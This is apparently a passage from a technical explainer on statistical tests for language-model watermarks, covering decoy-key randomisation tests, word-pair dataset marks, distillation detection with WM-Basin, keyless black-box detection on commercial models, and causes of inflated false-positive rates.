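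*TextSeal* avoids this kind of distortion by building on Gumbel-max, which leaves every token's probability unchanged on average over the keys. Plain Gumbel-max always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so TextSeal switches at random between two keys, by default using the second for a tenth of the tokens. The detector has no record of which key produced each token, so it computes −ln(1 − R) under both keys and adds the two values with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. It also gives more weight to positions where many tokens were plausible, because the key had more influence there.

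*TextSeal* reports that its mark passes to student models trained on a marked model's reasoning. The mark depends on three preceding tokens, which probably makes it harder to learn than one that depends on two. In Sander and colleagues' experiments with Gumbel-max, increasing the number of preceding tokens from two to four raised the average p-value from about 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻³.

The null distribution is also more complicated than the binomial. For unmarked text, each value of −ln(1 − R) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the detector approximates their weighted sum by a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance. On the million Wikipedia passages, the false alarm rate agreed with the calculated p-values down to about one in 10,000. A dispute over a model may depend on far smaller p-values, for which the tester has to rely on the approximation alone.

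## How do unused keys serve as the comparison?

TextSeal's gamma distribution is an approximation, but a tester can get a p-value without an approximation. The owner drew the key at random, so it could have been a different key. The tester scores the suspect model's text with the real key and with unused keys, then counts how many unused keys score at least as high as the real one. If the model isn't watermarked, the real key should not stand out, because any pattern in the text, such as a phrase the model often repeats, is as likely to raise an unused key's score as the real key's. The tester therefore doesn't need to make assumptions about how the model writes.

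*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) used this comparison to decide whether a single passage carries a watermark. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) applied it to whole models. As with the random numbers in news articles, the tester compares the suspect model's loss on a published random string with its loss on unused strings. This requires grey-box access, but two methods from 2026 need only the suspect model's text.

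Statisticians call such a procedure a randomisation test. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, reserve the name for tests that rely only on a random draw that someone actually made. Their example is an Australian trial in which six hospital wards lost their weekend health services one after another, in random order. To test whether patients then stayed longer, they compared the real order with all 720 possible orders and got a p-value of 0.083. When they instead reshuffled the months in which patients arrived, which nobody had randomised, the p-value rounded to zero. That calculation assumes that patients from different months are interchangeable, which could be false if illness is seasonal. In a watermark test, the key corresponds to the order of the wards.

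### A key made of word pairs

In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang mark a dataset by making certain pairs of words occur together more often. They rank the dataset's words by how many examples contain them and keep those ranked 50 to 500. These words can form about 100,000 pairs, and the key is 250 of those pairs, chosen at random.

GPT-5 then edits the dataset in three rounds. For each example, a program lists the key pairs that have only one of their two words in the text. GPT-5 either adds the missing word or removes the one that is there, wherever it can without changing the meaning. Both edits raise the correlation between the two words, because words correlate when they tend to be present together and absent together. One question changed from "Which best describes what keeps the Moon orbiting around Earth?" to "Which is found by scientists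 to best describe what keeps the Moon circling Earth?"

To test a suspect model, the tester asks it 20,000 times to generate a question and records which words each reply contains. For every candidate pair, the tester computes the correlation between the two words across the replies and subtracts their correlation in the original dataset. This accounts for ordinary associations, such as between "Moon" and "Earth". If the difference is at least 0.03, the pair counts as raised.

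Suppose there are N candidate pairs, of which d are in the key. If K pairs are raised and X of those are in the key, the score is

X/d − (K − X)/(N − d),

the share of key pairs that are raised minus the share of other pairs that are raised. Once the replies are in, N, d and K are the same for every possible key, so a key scores higher only if it contains more of the raised pairs.

### Counting every key that could have come up

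This makes it possible to compare the real key with all the others without trying them one by one. Take 20 candidate pairs, 5 of them in the key, and suppose that 6 pairs are raised, 4 of which are in the key. The score is 4/5 − 2/15, or 0.67. The owner could have drawn C(20, 5) = 15,504 different keys. Those that would have scored at least as high contain four or five of the raised pairs:

- four raised pairs and one other: C(6, 4) × C(14, 1) = 15 × 14 = 210 keys;
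- five raised pairs: C(6, 5) = 6 keys.

The p-value is 216/15,504, or about 0.014. In general it is

the sum, for i from X to d, of C(K, i) × C(N − K, d − i) / C(N, d),

which is the upper tail of the hypergeometric distribution, the distribution for draws without replacement.

The proof that the false-positive rate is at most α treats everything except the key as fixed, as the proofs for ranks and triggers do. Here, the suspect's replies are fixed, and therefore so are the raised pairs. Every set of d pairs was equally likely to become the key, so X follows exactly the hypergeometric distribution that the tester used for the p-value. Let c be the smallest count whose p-value is at most α. The test declares a mark only if X is at least c, and the probability of that is the p-value of c, which is at most α. If no count has a p-value that small, the test never declares a mark.

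In the small example, three raised pairs in the key would give a p-value of 0.13. At α = 0.05 the test therefore needs four to reject the null hypothesis, so its actual false-positive rate is 1.4 percent.

As with DyePack, the suspect's replies may depend on one another in any way, so the tester does not have to remove repeated phrases, as they would for the green-token count. The pairs may also depend on one another. If an unmarked model uses "planet" in an unusual way, many pairs that contain "planet" may rise together, but the owner's draw still determines how many of them are in the key.

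The tester may choose the threshold after seeing the replies, as long as the choice doesn't depend on which pairs are in the key. Trying ten thresholds and reporting the smallest p-value would break this rule. The original dataset must also be independent of the draw, because an owner who could alter it after the draw could make the key pairs look raised. A judge should ask for a dated commitment to both the dataset and the key.

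### How well the word pairs work

Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang marked 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks and fine-tuned four language models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on the marked questions. They repeated each of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark with five keys. The median p-value for each combination ranged from 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.0078. At α = 0.05, the test detected the mark in 58 of the 60 runs.

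With the same number of queries, Sander and colleagues' text-only token scoring detected 10 of 60, when about 3 would be expected by chance. A third method, TRACE, detected 36. It uses a SynthID-watermarked model to reword the dataset, then scores only positions in the suspect model's text where a separate model assigns reasonable probability to many tokens. *Leave No TRACE* (2025), which introduced the method, reports significant detection on all four of its datasets, but a weaker signal when outputs are short or predictable. Exam questions are short, which may explain some of the misses.

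The comparison probably favors the word pairs slightly. GPT-5 made their edits, while the other two methods used Llama 3.1 8B because they need control over each token, which OpenAI's interface does not offer. The green-list mark was also weak, adding 1 to the scores of green tokens, while some other experiments add 4. A tester who can see next-token predictions has another option in reading mode. On Llama 3 8B, this option gave median p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower, compared with medians between 0.00001 and 0.002 for the word pairs. The word pairs did better on the other three models, even though they used only text.

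The test also works with fewer replies. For Llama 3 8B, 5,000 replies were enough for a p-value below 0.01 on all three benchmarks. Four different wordings of the request all gave p-values below 0.001. Another language model, used as a judge, rated 96 percent of the marked MMLU questions as still having the same correct answer, compared with 84 percent after SynthID rewording and 82 percent after green-list rewording. A benchmark's maintainer may still not want to lose 4 percent of the questions.

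### Decoy keys and the smallest possible p-value

Most scores have no formula that covers every possible key, and there are far too many keys to try them all. The tester can instead draw M decoy keys in the same way as the owner drew the real one. If b of the decoys score at least as high as the real key, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (M + 1).

Suppose the real key and 999 decoys were all drawn in the same way. If the suspect model is unmarked, its text has no connection with any of these keys, so nobody could use the 1,000 scores to work out which key is the real one. The scores are therefore exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If there are no ties, the real key is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, and it comes first with probability one in 1,000. Ties raise b, so they can only make a false positive less likely.

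The smallest possible p-value is 1/(M + 1), which occurs when the real key beats every decoy. A significance level of 0.001 therefore requires at least 999 decoys. The hospital trial had a similar limit of 1/720, or about 0.0014, however strong the effect on patients.

Leaving out the two 1s in the formula raises the false-positive rate. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found this error in many genetics papers and programs. With 100 decoys and α = 0.01, a tester who used b/M would flag an unmarked model whenever its real key came first or second among the 101 keys, which happens about 2 percent of the time. If the key came first, the tester would report a p-value of zero, which is significant at any level. Phipson and Smyth calculate that a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 reshufflings each would produce about 30 such zeros even if no gene had any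 effect. An owner who tests many suspect models can likewise get p-values of zero for unmarked ones.

The formula is exact if the decoys all differ from one another and from the real key. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out this condition for this kind of test. Accidental repeats make the formula slightly too cautious.

When the real key beats every decoy, testers want to report by how much. Wei and colleagues give the distance between its score and the decoys' average score, in standard deviations. Four standard deviations would be very strong evidence if the scores followed a normal curve, but the decoys give little information about the curve's shape beyond their highest score. Without assuming a normal curve, a p-value of one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 decoys.

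### Comparing keys through a probe model

*Watermark Basins*, by Chang and colleagues, introduces WM-Basin, a method that uses decoys to detect distillation. Token scoring can find a student's inherited watermark only where the student repeats a context from the teacher's text, so Chang and colleagues wanted a score that could combine weak evidence from all of the student's text.

The test uses a probe, a small unmarked language model, to turn text into a list of numbers. This list, called the gradient, describes how each of the probe's adjustable parameters would have to change to make a given answer more likely. Two collections of text with similar statistical tendencies should produce gradients that point in similar directions, even if the collections share no sentences.

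The test has four steps:

1. The teacher answers 512 questions with the real key, and again with each of 999 decoys. The tester averages the gradients for each key and compresses each average to 8,192 numbers, which gives one reference vector per key.
2. The suspect answers 1,900 different questions on the same subject. The tester turns the first 512 tokens of each answer into a gradient in the same way and averages the results.
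3. The tester collects answers from 43 public unmarked models, finds the 100 directions in which their gradients vary most, and removes these directions from the suspect's vector and from all the reference vectors.
4. The tester measures the cosine similarity between the suspect's vector and each reference vector. This is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The rank of the real key gives the p-value.

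The third step is necessary because most of a gradient reflects the subject and format of the answers. Suppose vectors had only three numbers, and the first two reflected these features. The suspect's vector is (10, 0, 1), the real key's is (10, 3, 1) and a decoy's is (10, 0, −1). The suspect's similarity is 0.96 to the real key and 0.98 to the decoy, so the decoy matches better. Removing the first two numbers changes the similarities to 1 and −1, so the real key matches better.

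The argument about shuffled cards applies because the procedure treats all 1,000 keys alike. Each key has its own set of teacher answers, and the suspect's questions do not depend on which key is real. As in the earlier rank test, a poor score would reduce power without raising the false positive rate.

### What WM-Basin detects

Chang and colleagues trained student models of 24 different designs on mathematical reasoning generated by a teacher model with the TextSeal mark. They used three versions of the mark, in which the choice of each token depended on the previous one, two or three tokens, and trained 1,200 students for each version. The table gives the share of students detected at three false-positive rates.

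| Preceding tokens | WM-Basin at 5% / 1% / 0.1% | Token scoring at 5% / 1% / 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% / 86% / 79% | 71% / 52% / 29% |
| 2 | 86% / 78% / 66% | 52% / 29% / 12% |
| 3 | 80% / 65% / 45% | 20% / 7% / 1.3% |

At the strictest level, a student counts as detected only if the real key beats all 999 decoys. With three preceding tokens, this happened for 45 percent of the students, while token scoring was barely better than chance.

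An appendix to *Watermark Basins* reports that token scoring can do better than the table suggests when it weights positions as TextSeal's own detector does. For one student design and one preceding token, the weighting raised detection at the 0.1 percent level from 28 to 60 percent. WM-Basin has no figure at that level because its set of 991 keys was too small to give a p-value of 0.001. With three preceding tokens, weighted token scoring still detected far fewer students than WM-Basin at the 1 percent level, 24 percent compared with 98 percent.

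WM-Basin mostly missed students that had failed to learn mathematics. Students based on Gemma 2 2B solved only 11 percent of a set of school problems after training. With one preceding token, WM-Basin detected 7 percent of these students at the strictest level, while token scoring detected 88 percent. Chang and colleagues argue that a rival can escape WM-Basin only by giving up the ability it wanted to copy, but their own results include at least one exception. Students based on Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87 percent of the problems, yet with three preceding tokens WM-Basin detected only 24 percent of these students at the strictest level.

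A negative result is informative only about the subject tested, so the tester also has to guess what the student learned. Chang and colleagues tested 100 student models trained on mathematics problems, using questions on various subjects and rebuilding the detector for each subject. With three preceding tokens and a 1 percent false-positive rate, they detected 83 percent of the students using new questions from the collection that had supplied the training problems. The detection rate was 38 percent with another collection of mathematics problems, 10 percent with simpler school problems, 4 percent with programming tasks and 1 percent with general conversation.

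### Cost, access and resolution

Unused keys can also serve as the comparison in tests based on green tokens. Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, ran reading mode with a million keys instead of relying on the binomial distribution. They did so because their early experiments suggested that a model, a text and a key can interact in ways that invalidate the binomial calculation, even after careful removal of repeats.

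| | Word pairs | WM-Basin | Green tokens in reading mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the suspect | Text only | Text only | Next-token predictions |
| What the owner must control | The dataset before publication | The teacher, with any key | The dataset before publication |
| Material from the suspect | 20,000 generated questions | 1,900 answers | Predictions throughout the marked text |
| Keys compared | All possible keys, by formula | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
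| Smallest p-value | No fixed floor; a median of 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ in one setting | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

The difference in resolution comes largely from the computing time each extra key takes. In reading mode, the tester obtains the suspect's predictions once and recounts them with a new green list for each key, which is quick. For WM-Basin, each key needs a new set of teacher answers and gradients, which takes about 27 minutes on one graphics processor. The set of 1,000 keys took about 450 hours, but the owner can reuse it for every suspect, and each further test takes about 1.6 hours. At 27 minutes per key, the 100,000 keys needed for a p-value of one in 100,000 would take about 45,000 hours, although Chang and colleagues suggest that a finer resolution can take little computing.

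Reading mode has a different weakness. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe their p-value as valid without further assumptions once the keys are exchangeable. But as the WaterMax example showed, drawing the keys at random is not enough to make them exchangeable in reading mode, because only the real key influenced the text that the suspect reads.

The two text-only methods avoid this problem, but they differ in how easily an outsider can check them. To check the word pairs, a judge needs the key, the list of candidate pairs, the original dataset and the suspect's replies, and can then repeat the calculation on an ordinary computer. Checking WM-Basin requires running the owner's private teacher with 1,000 different keys. An owner could produce a false match by preparing the real key's answers differently from the decoys'. To prevent this, the judge could draw the decoys, shuffle them with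 the real key and keep the order secret until the owner has delivered all 1,000 reference vectors.

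## Can a watermark be detected without the key?

Without the key, an outsider can only look for a watermark's side effects. The outsider may be a regulator checking whether a chatbot marks its text as EU law requires, or a rival checking for a watermark before it trains a student model on the chatbot's answers.

The null hypothesis therefore becomes that the service applies no watermark from a particular family of schemes that share a mechanism. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents one test for each of three families. The tester has black-box access and cannot control the temperature, which sets how random the replies are.

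Rejecting the null hypothesis does not show whose watermark it is. The tests are also designed for a watermark that a service applies as it generates text. They would probably miss a student model that was only trained on watermarked text, because the test prompts are so unlike ordinary training data.

### Green lists

A green list depends on the last few tokens but not on earlier ones, so Gloaguen and colleagues vary the recent and earlier tokens separately. They ask the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 3 3 3 3" with a random word from a list of four fruits. The repeated digits fill the part of the text that determines the green list, and "I bought" comes before it. They combine ten verbs with nine digits and collect 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations.

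1. The tester picks the fruit that the model names most often, say mangoes. For each combination, the tester converts the share p of answers that name it into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). This gives a table with a row for each verb and a column for each digit.
2. The tester flags a value as high or low if it differs from the median of its row by more than 1.96 standard deviations, using the typical spread within a row.
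3. For each column, the tester counts the high flags and the low flags and keeps the larger count.
4. The test score S is the largest of these column counts minus the smallest.

Suppose the watermark adds 2 to the score of every green token, and the model normally outputs "mangoes" half the time. If "mangoes" is green after "3 3 3 3" and the other fruits are not, its probability rises to about 88 percent, whatever the verb. That column may have nine or ten flags while another has none, so S is 9 or 10. In an unmarked model, the flags should be scattered, and S should be small.

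To get a p-value, the tester shuffles the 90 values 10,000 times and finds how often a shuffled table has an S at least as large as the real one. This is valid only if an unmarked model's choice does not depend on the digit. Unlike in the comparison with decoy keys, the tester has not drawn anything at random that could justify the shuffle, so the test is closer to reshuffling the months in Zhang and Zhao's hospital example.

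That assumption could easily be false. People are more likely to buy nine cherries than nine pineapples, and a language model may have learned this. Such a preference would appear under every verb, just as a green list's effect would, and collecting more answers would only make it clearer. Repeating the digit four times probably weakens the association, but nobody has a bound on how much remains. A careful tester would try other contexts and word lists, since a green list should affect choices among all kinds of words.

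Shuffling the whole table also assumes that the verb doesn't matter, although cherries may well be more likely after "I picked". Shuffling only within rows would avoid this assumption. The published results suggest that it matters, because the median p-value was 1.000 for four of seven unmarked models at the normal temperature, when a well-behaved p-value would usually be nearer 0.5. Here the error makes the test less likely to report a watermark, but it also shows that the shuffled tables imitate an unmarked model poorly.

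Estimating the shares adds noise of about five percentage points either way for a share near one half. This would be harmless if the true share were the same in all 90 combinations, because the shuffle would then shuffle the noise too. When the shares differ, so does the amount of noise in the log-odds. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest resampling the answers many times and reporting the median p-value, which was fairly stable with 100 answers per combination. They call this a heuristic and left it out of their main results to save computing time.

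### Fixed keys

In the scheme of Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, the key is a long list of random numbers. For each answer, a program starts at a random place in the list and uses the numbers in order to choose the tokens. The same prompt and the same starting place always give the same answer, so a list of length k allows at most k different answers to one prompt. After n answers, the expected number of different ones is

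k × (1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ),

where (1 − 1/k)ⁿ is the probability that none of the n answers used a given starting place.

Gloaguen and colleagues ask the service 1,000 times to continue "This is the story of" and keep answers of 50 tokens. They should see about 251 different answers if k = 256, about 791 if k = 2,048, and 1,000 if the model is unmarked. They plot the number of different answers against the number collected and compare the curve with a straight line using a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one set of values tends to be larger than another.

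The count is good evidence, but the p-value is unreliable. The Mann–Whitney test requires independent observations, whereas each point on a running count either equals the previous point or exceeds it by one, and the straight line isn't data. Resampling the answers to smooth the curve doesn't make the points independent, because the new curves reuse the same answers.

As a result, the p-value depends on how many points the tester records. For k = 2,048 and the same 1,000 answers, the expected curve gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ if the tester records the count after every answer, but about 0.07 if the tester records it after every tenth answer.

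In effect, the test flags a service at α = 0.05 once roughly 75 of the 1,000 answers are repeats, if repeats accumulate as chance collisions would. This fixed rule may be sensible, but it does not hold the false-positive rate at 5 percent. The rate is close to zero for an unmarked model with varied answers and close to 100 percent for one with repetitive answers.

Longer answers can help distinguish a fixed-key watermark from an unmarked model that repeats itself. Gloaguen and colleagues found that unmarked models' repeats fall exponentially with length, and estimate that slightly more than 200 tokens would eliminate them even at a low temperature. A fixed key would still allow only k different answers. Claude 3's answers were so uniform that they had to raise the length to 75 tokens. But a service that stores and reuses its replies would also keep repeating itself at any length.

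### Caches

Some schemes keep a cache of contexts they have used and turn the watermark off when one recurs. This lets a tester compare the same service with and without its watermark. The tester sends a prompt that asks the model to copy out a long random string and then pick one of two fruits. If the string stays the same, every answer after the first is unmarked. To get watermarked answers every time, the tester clears the cache before each question by waiting or changing accounts.

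The tester collects 75 answers under each condition and applies Fisher's exact test. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the preference is the same under both conditions. If the model picks the first fruit 38 times with the cache full and 60 times with it empty, the p-value is about 0.0003.

This is the soundest of the three p-values, since it assumes only that the answers are independent and that the model's preference stays constant. The second assumption is the weaker one. The provider might update the model between the two sets of questions, or send them to machines that run it slightly differently, and either could produce a false positive. The test can also miss a watermark if the cache lasts longer than the tester waits, because both sets of answers are then unmarked.

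### Results on open and commercial models

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the tests on seven open models in eleven main scenarios, two without a watermark and nine with one, and reported median p-values over 100 repetitions. The table gives the range of these medians across the models and the results for three commercial services. The ranges include four more green-list settings from an appendix.

| Test | Unmarked | Mark of the matching family | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
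|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 0.149 to 1.000 | 0.000 to 0.179 | 0.998 | 0.638 | 0.683 |
| Fixed key | 0.525 to 0.994 | below 10⁻⁵⁹ (k = 256); 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.004 (k = 2,048) | 0.938 | 0.844 | 0.938 |
| Cache | 0.504 to 0.734 | 0.018 or less | 0.51 | 0.135 | 0.478 |

With 10,000 shuffles, the smallest correct p-value is 0.0001, so the "0.000" in the first row means very small rather than zero. At OpenAI's November 2024 prices for GPT-4o, the three tests cost about $2.43, $0.28 and $0.10.

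The medians obscure some missed detections. On Qwen2 7B, the green-list test failed to reach significance at the 0.05 level in two of eight settings. On Llama 2 13B, it detected one weak watermark in only 54 percent of runs. For Yi 1.5 9B, the published detection rates in three settings are zero at α = 0.05 but 100 percent at the stricter α = 0.01, which is impossible.

The fixed-key test also flagged unmarked Qwen2 in 10 percent of runs at α = 0.05, and the cache test did the same for unmarked Llama 2 70B at the lower temperature. A tester who runs all three tests on a service should divide α by three. Otherwise, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 15 percent even if each test has a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

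None of the tests rejected its null hypothesis for GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gloaguen and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion about whether those models were watermarked. They report detection rates on open models with known schemes but prove no theorem about the tests' power, and a provider could have used a scheme outside the three families.

A provider can also make a known scheme harder to detect. Gloaguen and colleagues switched the watermark off for every second query, and most of the tests still worked. But the fixed-key test was easy to weaken with a long key. When the program ignored the key for a random 5 percent of tokens, the p-value for k = 2,048 rose to 0.65. They also tried a Gumbel-max watermark that switches on only after unpredictable text. This weakened the fixed-key test faster than it weakened the owner's detector.

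### Services that now mark their text

The commercial results describe models from 2024. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, November 2026), a study of attacks on watermarks, reports that OpenAI now watermarks its models' text too, and cites an October technical report on the scheme, textGrain.

Google's SynthID-Text shifts the model's preferences in a way that depends on the preceding tokens, although it does not use an ordinary green list. Gloaguen and colleagues applied their green-list test to Gemma 7B watermarked with SynthID-Text and got a median p-value of 0.000 over 100 runs. The number of repeated digits had to exactly match the number of preceding tokens the scheme uses, whereas for ordinary green lists it only had to be large enough. Their procedure for estimating that number takes another 5,000 queries, or 50,000 for a more reliable version.

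The researchers then tested Gemini 1.5 Flash and found no sign of the watermark. But they had used the programming interface, and Google had said that it watermarked text in the Gemini app and website. Testing the website would have meant typing in thousands of prompts by hand. A result for one way of reaching a model may therefore not hold for another.

Claude's watermark is also a version of SynthID-Text, which Aaronson, in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, traces to the Gumbel method he proposed at OpenAI in 2022. Anthropic says that readers will not be able to distinguish marked text from unmarked text. A keyless test could still succeed by comparing 9,000 answers to nearly identical questions, which no reader does.

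The result on Gemma makes the green-list test a natural candidate for Claude, but does not show that it would work there. Carmona and colleagues say that a few queries are enough to identify an undisclosed scheme, which is optimistic given the numbers above. Their experiments used SynthID as Google released it, because the versions that Anthropic and OpenAI run are not public.

### An auditor with an on/off switch

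A provider that admits to watermarking its text could help an outsider detect the watermark without revealing the key. In *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) propose that the provider give an accredited auditor a version of the service in which the watermark can be switched on and off. Their method, TTP-Detect, uses this access to judge whether an individual text is watermarked.

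The auditor first collects marked and unmarked continuations of 6,000 passages and trains a small language model to tell them apart. To test a disputed text, the auditor sends its first 50 tokens to the service and collects 16 marked and 16 unmarked continuations. Four scores measure which group the disputed text resembles more. Three use the small model's internal representation of the text, and the fourth uses how predictable the text's tokens are under another model. A weighted combination of the four scores determines the verdict.

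The null hypothesis is that the text comes from the provider's own unmarked output, and the alternative is that it comes from the provider's marked output. An essay by a person or another company's model fits neither hypothesis, but it may still resemble the marked samples more closely because of its style. Wang and colleagues propose setting the threshold on a large collection of harmless unmarked texts, so the false-positive rate is known only for texts like those.

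With Llama 3.1 8B as the provider's model, TTP-Detect recognised 98 percent of texts with a green-list mark and wrongly flagged 2 percent of unmarked ones. These texts continued web passages like those used for training. For SynthID, the detection rate was 86.5 percent and the false positive rate was 7 percent. On a different collection of longer texts, the SynthID detection rate was 87.5 percent, but the false positive rate was 21.5 percent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has more difficulty detecting marks designed to leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average.

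Even these rates may be optimistic, because the thresholds seem to be the ones that did best on the test texts, not ones fixed beforehand for a chosen false-positive rate. Wang and colleagues also report the best F1, a measure of accuracy that combines misses and false alarms, over all possible thresholds, and it matches the F1 implied by the listed rates.

The auditor must also trust that the switch changes only the watermark, because the procedure doesn't check this. If the unmarked setting ran an older version of the model, the small model would learn to recognise the newer version's style, and the auditor would report that style as a watermark.

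### Testing for any change at all

A simpler question is whether a service gives the same distribution of answers as a reference model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) addresses this question for customers who pay a company to run an open model such as Llama and want to know whether they are getting the original. The null hypothesis is P = Q, where P is the distribution of the reference model's answers and Q is the distribution of the service's answers.

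The tester sends the same prompts to both and measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions where they have the same token. The test score is

average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups.

The score should be close to zero if P and Q are equal. If they differ, answers tend to resemble others from their own group more than those from the other group, and the score rises.

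The tester can obtain a p-value by shuffling the answers between the two groups. The shuffle is justified here because the service's answers and the reference model's come from the same distribution under the null hypothesis, P = Q. The tester therefore needs no assumption about the service's choice of fruit or digits, or about the variety of its answers.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts from Wikipedia and collected an average of ten answers to each. At α = 0.05, their test had a median power of 77.4 percent against watermarked models and models whose parameters had been stored less precisely to save computing. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time. In summer 2024 they tested 31 versions of four Llama models offered by commercial providers, spending less than a dollar on each test, and flagged 11.

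Since all these changes raise the same score, a tester cannot tell from a rejection which one occurred. The 11 flagged services may have added a watermark, compressed the model or mishandled a sampling setting. The test also needs a trustworthy reference, which the published parameters provide for an open model. For a closed model such as Claude, an outsider could use answers saved before the watermark was introduced, but any other update since then would also cause a rejection.

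Newer versions of the test make different comparisons. *DiFR* (2025), a study of how to verify AI services, describes one by Zhu and colleagues that draws one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the reference model. It uses the local model's probabilities to rank each service answer among the local ones, then checks whether those ranks are evenly spread. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses when it acts as an agent. Both still test for any difference from the reference model.

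An auditor with Wang and colleagues' switch could narrow this down by running the equality test on the service's own two settings. A rejection would show that the switch changes the output. To attribute the change to a watermark, the auditor would still need to inspect what the switch does or use a test aimed at a particular family of watermarks.

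## When is the real false-positive rate higher than the stated one?

A threshold based on too few reference models or a count that includes repeated tokens, both discussed earlier, can make the real false-positive rate higher than the stated one. Other causes are a wrong assumption about how unmarked models score on average, a key that happens to suit many models, repeated testing, and owners who choose their evidence dishonestly.

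### A comparison that is fair only on average

STAMP, which Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi introduced in 2025, tests whether a model was trained on a published dataset. The owner has a language model reword the dataset several times, each time with a green-list watermark under a different key, then publishes one version and keeps the others private. Later the tester measures the suspect's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is low when a model finds a text predictable, so a model that trained on the published version should have a lower perplexity on it than on the private ones. For each question i the tester computes

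dᵢ = perplexity of the published version − average perplexity of the private versions,

and uses a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the average difference is significantly below zero. The p-value assumes that the differences average zero for a model that never saw the dataset.

Before the owner draws the keys, all the versions are equally predictable on average, because the owner makes them in the same way. Once the keys are drawn, the versions are fixed texts, and one may be easier to predict than the others. For example, a key's green lists may happen to favour common phrasings, which affects every question in that version. The t-test allows for differences between questions but not between keys, so the real false-positive rate can be higher than the stated one.

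Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang re-tested STAMP in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, using 1,000 random sets of keys on two models that had not trained on the data. At a nominal level of 5 percent, STAMP's false-positive rate reached 15.8 percent on MMLU questions. Their own word-pair test, which compares whole keys, generally stayed at or below its nominal level in the same kind of check.

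Keeping more private versions hardly helps. If a version's average perplexity varies from key to key with standard deviation σ, the difference between one published version and the average of m private ones has standard deviation σ√(1 + 1/m). Going from four private versions to eight lowers that standard deviation by 5 percent, and going from four to an unlimited number would lower it by only 11 percent. In the re-test, going from four to eight reduced the spread by 3 to 7 percent.

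Asking more questions raises the false-positive rate further. The t-values would produce a rate of 15.8 percent if they followed a normal curve 1.64 times as wide as the test assumes. If the keys account for all of the extra width, four times as many questions would raise the rate to about 28 percent, because the standard error in the t-test would shrink while the shift caused by the keys stayed the same.

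STAMP's original procedure also clips the top 5 percent of outliers among the differences, which introduces a bias. Suppose one rewording in twenty is awkward and has a perplexity of 110, the rest have a perplexity of 10, and the owner keeps so many private versions that their average is always 15. For an unmarked model, the difference is −5 for nineteen questions in twenty and 95 for the twentieth, so the average is zero. Clipping the 95 to 15 lowers the average to −4, and the model appears to have been trained on the published version.

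With clipping, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang found average differences between −0.37 and −0.73 for unmarked models, and false-positive rates above the stated level for every model and dataset they tried. The bias was larger with eight private versions than with four. This fits the example, since averaging more private versions smooths out their outliers but not those of the published version.

An owner who picks the published version at random can avoid both problems by ranking all the versions by the suspect model's average perplexity and seeing where the published one falls. This test is exact for the same reason as the comparison with decoy keys, but a p-value of 0.01 requires 99 private versions. The owner could instead pick a version at random separately for each question. With five versions of every question, the published one would have the lowest perplexity under an unmarked model for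 about one question in five, and the number of such questions would follow a binomial distribution. But the published dataset would mix five keys, which might make the mark harder to learn.

### One key used on many models

A random key guarantees only an average. Let F(k) be the share of unmarked models that the key k flags. The average of F(k) over all keys is at most α, and Markov's inequality limits how many keys can be much worse than that:

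share of keys with F(k) ≥ c is at most α/c.

If the false-positive rate averaged over all keys is α, at most a fraction α/c of the keys can flag a share c or more of unmarked models, because any more would push the average above α. With α = 0.05, up to one key in ten could flag at least half of all unmarked models, compared with at most one in 500 with α = 0.001. An owner who wants to be 99 percent sure of drawing a key that flags fewer than 10 percent of unmarked models should therefore use α = 0.001.

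Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026) found a bad key in *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*. Their watermark, TwinMark, hides 64 secret bits in the outputs of an image classifier, and the test checks how well a suspect model's outputs reproduce them. They trained ten unmarked classifiers and distilled two students from each, which gave 30 unmarked models. With one fresh key per model and α = 0.001, the test flagged none of them. They then tried 100 keys on every model. Of these, 98 gave no false positives, but one gave false positives on 18 of the 30 models.

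This was somewhat unlucky but is consistent with the stated level. At α = 0.001, at most one key in 600 can flag 60 percent of unmarked models, so a set of 100 keys has at most a 15 percent chance of including such a key.

The false alarms occurred together because unmarked classifiers for the same task get almost identical scores on this test. For a given key, the scores that Karim and colleagues computed from the classifiers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.98 between models. Testing ten unmarked models therefore provides little more information about a key than testing one.

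Chang and colleagues measured how the false alarms of WM-Basin, their test for distilled language models, are spread over its 1,000 keys. They ran it at α = 0.05 on 129 combinations of 43 public models and three temperatures. Because the test ranks the keys, exactly 50 of them count as detections for each combination if there are no ties, so the false-positive rate averaged over all keys is 5 percent. The rate for a particular key can be much higher if the test flags the same keys for many models.

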